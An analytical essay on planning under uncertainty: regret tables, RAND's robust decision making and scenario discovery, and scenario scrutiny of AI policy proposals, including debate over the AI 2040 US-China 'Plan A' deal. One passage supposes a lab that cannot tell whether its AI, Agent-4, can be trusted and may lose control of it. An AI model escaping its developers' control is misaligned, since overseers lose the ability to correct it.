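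She doesn't need exact probabilities, though. If the two futures with more automation are equally likely, retraining has the highest expected score when the chance that machines take few jobs is above 53%. The permanent income is best when that chance is below 25%, and the benefits are best in between. Forecasters who disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 45% therefore don't need to settle the question, because both figures lead to the same policy. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* similarly argues that an AI strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but that most work only in some, so planners have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

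Choosing the smallest maximum regret has faults of its own, several of which Savage described. It gives a one-in-a-million disaster as much weight as a likely one, and people can manipulate the result by misreporting what worries them. The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy that scores 0, 0 and 14. Its largest regret is 10, so the minister would never pick it. But it raises the best score in the most automated future to 14. The largest regret of the benefits then rises to 9, while that of the permanent income stays at 7. A minister following the rule would now choose the permanent income, although neither policy has changed.

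The minister can also choose a policy now and plan to change it. With the weights the economist gave these futures earlier (30% for few jobs, 50% for half and 20% for most), the benefits have the highest expected score, 5.8. If the running cost of a machine then falls below $15 an hour, the permanent income scores higher than the benefits under the updated weights, 6.1 to 5.6. Starting with the benefits and switching if the cost falls is therefore better than committing to either policy, as long as switching lowers the score by less than about half a point. RAND considers adaptive strategies like this the most common way to achieve robustness, but warns that leaders sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices.

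### A search for failures

RAND had good reason to want a method that doesn't depend on prediction. In 1964, a panel of experts used a technique that RAND researchers had developed to make eight projections for the year 2000, including mines on the Moon and a universal language. Seven did not come true as the panel had imagined. People also struggle to compare many futures in their heads. RAND cites research finding that mental simulations usually involve no more than three main variables and six steps.

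Robust decision making, the method in the 2003 study, gives that part of the work to a computer:

1. Analysts write a program that turns a set of assumptions into an outcome, and use it to generate futures that are as varied as the evidence allows.
2. They run each candidate policy through these futures and record its regret, or whether it meets a target.
3. They search for futures in which a promising policy does badly, and look for what those futures have in common.
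4. They revise the policy, often by adding a rule for changing course, and search again.

Between rounds, people suggest new futures and policies, and remove futures that turn out to be impossible. RAND advises analysts to include doubtful futures at first, since leaving out an important one does more harm than including an absurd one.

Suppose the ministry's benefit fund can support 15% of the workforce. The economist varies the share of workers who lose their jobs to machines, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points, and the share of those workers who find no other work, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. If 40% of workers lose their jobs and half of them find no other work, 20% of the workforce needs support and the fund runs out. The fund runs out in 39 of the 100 futures these combinations produce.

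The computer then searches for a simple description of these failures, a step called scenario discovery. In 30 of the futures, at least 25% of workers lose their jobs and at least 60% of those workers find no other work. The fund fails in 29 of these 30 futures, and those 29 make up 74% of all the failures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, likewise chooses scenarios after the stress test. Planners who select scenarios by hand start with whatever seems important and uncertain, whereas scenario discovery defines scenarios by the conditions in which the policy fails.

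The economist adds a tax on machines, which pays for one more person for every two jobs machines take. The fund then fails in only seven futures. In all seven, at least 35% of workers lose their jobs and at least 90% of them never find another. The minister can decide whether to pay for protection against those futures as well.

The 39 failures out of 100 do not mean that the fund has a 39% chance of failing, because the economist spaced the futures evenly for convenience and they may not be equally likely. RAND finds probabilities more useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties remain. It recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, which is how the 53% threshold works.

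### What the model leaves out

In all of the economist's futures, the government collects the machine tax in full. If firms avoid half of it by moving machines abroad, the revised fund fails in 23 futures instead of seven. Searching the original 100 futures could never reveal this problem, and neither could running a million with finer steps, because the model gives firms no way to move machines abroad. RAND asks analysts to vary the relationships in a model as well as the numbers, but admits that this is harder to automate.

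The study's example of the danger is World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. World3 has 149 equations and tables, but RAND identifies four assumptions that push it towards collapse: growth is exponential, resources and the capacity to absorb pollution are limited, society notices and reacts to scarcity late, and the limits shrink under strain. Economists objected that the model has no prices. In a real market, a scarce metal becomes expensive, so people use less of it or find a substitute. An analyst who varied only the size of the metal reserves would never see this response. The missing prices may partly explain why the model still collapsed when Nebel and colleagues adjusted its parameters.

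Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied their method to sustainable development over the twenty-first century. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes one kind of policy suited to such problems, a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall without costing too much. Suppose a government limits emissions but sells extra permits at $50 a tonne. If cutting emissions costs $20 a tonne, firms cut them and meet the limit. If it costs $80, they buy extra permits, which limits their costs but lets emissions exceed the limit. The government can therefore act before settling how much cuts will cost. The policy would still fail if cuts were expensive and the climate turned out to be very sensitive, and a computer search should find this kind of combination.

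### Scenario scrutiny

Few AI policies come with a model that a computer could run, but people can still test them by writing scenarios. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that anyone with a proposal write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the proposal probably has a flaw.

Retraining is one of its examples. In the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines eventually found new kinds of work, so a government might plan to help people retrain again. Someone writing a scenario has to say what happens after AI can do all office work. The office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a person, but the writer then has to ask whether there are enough of those jobs and how long they will last. A company that can rent out AI office workers can also use AI researchers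 to improve robots, which then take the manual jobs too. The comparison with earlier machines fails because AI can also do the jobs that people are supposed to move into.

The group concludes that retraining is a bad proposal for such a future, which matches its score of 0 in the economist's table. But the story doesn't show that this future will happen, and retraining scores 10 if machines do few jobs. The post acknowledges this. Anyone who finds the story implausible can say so, and the two sides can then argue about which future to expect.

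A second example is laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In the group's earlier story, OpenBrain doesn't know in 2027 whether it can trust Agent-4, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of its AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. A liability law changes neither consequence. Its supporters can answer that they only meant to solve part of the problem, such as careless public releases. The group then asks them to describe a future in which the law does matter, and to consider how much they had to change the future they expect to arrive at it.

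The test also changed the group's plans. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could code better than the best engineers. While writing the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop this technology, and it became one of their priorities.

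Authors are also supposed to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is ignoring an obvious way to get more of what they want. A treaty fails this test if both countries would want to cheat and could do so safely, but the author has overlooked this. One reader objected that leaders such as President Trump don't follow their countries' incentives. AI Futures Project replied that the question is only a check, and that a plan may depend on a president acting irrationally if the author argues that he probably will. Another reader pointed out that every story also makes assumptions about who has the authority to decide and to overrule others, and wanted authors to state them.

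Passing the test proves little, because a plausible story shows only that a policy can succeed along one path, which may have a 1% chance of happening. The group compares the story to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a builder must submit to compete for the contract but which isn't enough to win it. The writer may also become attached to the story. *Rise of the futurists* (Brookings, 2020) warns that people who plan with a single scenario are more likely to anchor, or stick too closely to their first estimate. AI Futures Project thinks this may be the biggest risk of the exercise, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

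### *AI 2040* as a test of its own plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full-length example, *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the agreement, called Plan A, all AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments also make sure that either can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own in return. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

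*AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt Plan A, but doesn't predict that they will. It predicts what would follow if they did. The signing in 2029 is therefore a proposal, while the claim that other companies would then catch up is a conditional forecast. Another conditional forecast, quoted by a reader under the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), is that world output would grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. If no government adopts anything like Plan A, nobody will be able to score these forecasts.

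Plan A's authors compare it with four alternatives, which Zvi summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States could sabotage rival projects (Plan B), spend its lead on safety (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D) or help to shut down advanced AI development (Plan S). The authors sympathise with a shutdown, but think countries would be hard to persuade and the agreement would not last. The comparison matters because a bad plan may still be the best one available.

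### Would the deal work?

The forum post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the plan is only half of an agreement, because it details how each country could watch and cripple the other's computing but gives no procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to that. In the story, a training method is off limits if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The post questions whether two rivals would expose their economies to each other on those terms. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists, but his reply doesn't address the post's doubt that governments would sign it.

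Another objection in the post is that China would probably not want a deal. The plan assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the American lead is only about eight months, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to do so.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal breaks down, the race that follows would be faster and more dangerous than one that began today, because countries keep building chips during the pause. It also says that a country that broke the deal could start using all the prohibited software techniques at once, since the research would be public.

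How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the deal lasts.

| Chance of catastrophe without a deal | Chance if the deal breaks down | Deal lowers the risk if its chance of lasting is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 91% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

An optimist should therefore reject a deal with an even chance of lasting, while a pessimist should sign one that will almost certainly fail. More detail about the treaty cannot settle this, because they disagree about what would happen without a treaty.

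The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to stop anyone from racing after a breakdown. The forum post casts doubt on this part too. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, but governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree to judge whether an AI project is dangerous. They might therefore destroy the chips too late, or for an unrelated reason.

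Critics also worry about surveillance, because Plan A would let governments monitor nearly all use of AI. According to the forum post, the plan guarantees that companies keep no record of conversations only for computing equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would lack that protection. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with far more private use.

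One commenter on Zvi's post disputed the forecast, arguing that millions of AI systems as good as top human experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. If so, the delay would fail even if both governments kept their word. A reader of the launch post noted that the five plans being compared don't include one in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The comparison can't show that Plan A is better than a plan it leaves out.

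### Hopes and predictions in one story

Some critics object to the format as much as to the plan. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, argues that a scenario makes readers accept its assumptions, and that its detail creates a false sense of coherence. He also thinks it is fairly easy to write a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that this is very difficult, because good ideas kept conflicting with other parts of the story. Its experience with the pause supports this. But an author can usually find more than one consistent story, and an author who favours the policy will tend to choose one in which it works. A sceptic should therefore write some of the steps.

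Krier and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts, both found it hard to tell the authors' hopes from their predictions. In the forum post's example, an international consortium makes wise decisions, and readers can't tell whether the authors expect this to follow from the treaty or merely hope for it. The group concedes that "we do wish we could have done better here", and points to a supplement on the plan's assumptions. It labelled the adoption a recommendation and everything after it a prediction, which was clear enough at the start. But governments keep making choices for another eleven years, and each good choice could be a recommendation or a prediction.

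Another reader, Marius Hobbhahn, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that the plan was the best so far. Zvi rightly adds that every real future contains unlikely events, but a plan needs particular ones to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, gives a better answer when he argues that verification and transparency would help a lot even if governments did the rest badly or not at all. If he is right, the plan doesn't need every step to succeed. He and his co-authors could test this by writing a second story in which governments adopt only those two parts.

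### What players add

In a tabletop exercise, other people decide what each actor does. A single author has to imagine what the Chinese government, an AI company and the American president would each do, and may have one of them cooperate because the plot requires it. A player who represents China will look for ways to gain from the treaty or escape it. AI Futures Project values its exercises partly because each player follows the incentives of a role. Players can also find options the group had missed, such as the lie detector they invented while it was writing *AI 2027*.

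Exercises are good at revealing that something can go wrong, but a few games will miss a lot. If a treaty collapses in 10% of games, there is a 66% chance that it won't collapse in any of four games. With 25 games, about as many as the group ran for *AI 2027*, that chance falls to 7%.

But even a thousand games wouldn't show how likely the treaty is to collapse. The players are not the leaders they represent, they know that nobody will die, and they may compress a year of negotiation into minutes. If none of them understands how Chinese ministries work, they will make the same mistake in every game. Krier calls the community around these scenarios extremely homogenous, which would make such mistakes more likely. The organisers' rules also limit the results, much as a computer model's assumptions do. If the rules let inspectors detect every hidden data centre, players can't discover that inspections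 fail. A ministry would learn more by changing the players and rules between games than by repeating the same game.

### The detail each use requires

| Use | Detail it needs | Detail it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a few policies | Roughly how well each policy does in each future | Anything that affects all the policies equally |
| Robust decision making | Quantities the computer can vary, and a clear definition of failure | Characters and plot |
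| Scenario scrutiny | Who acts at each step, what they want, what they have the power to do, and in what order | Names and exact months |
| Tabletop exercise | The starting position, the goals and powers of each role, and the rules | Whatever the players will decide |

Comparing policies often takes little precision. In the economist's original table, retraining scores 10 if machines do few jobs. With any score above 7 and below 15, the benefits would still have the smallest maximum regret. She can leave that score rough and spend her time on scores that might change the choice.

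A scenario that tests a policy needs dates mainly where one step depends on another. Ngo suggested removing dates from *AI 2040* because readers would fixate on the year in the title, while Zvi thinks a story like this can't work without them. The plan requires that countries be able to verify a pause before they agree to one. If the verification technology takes three years to develop, work on it has to start at least three years before the agreement, whether that comes in 2029 or 2031. The calendar year does matter for the race to superintelligence, because a treaty signed after one side has built it is too late.

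The group compares its approach to planning an invasion. A plan that says only that everyone will land and drive towards the capital leaves out which army will take the harbour and whether it will do so before the reinforcements need it. The landing won't follow any timetable exactly, but writing one down shows whether the ships are due to arrive before the harbour is open.
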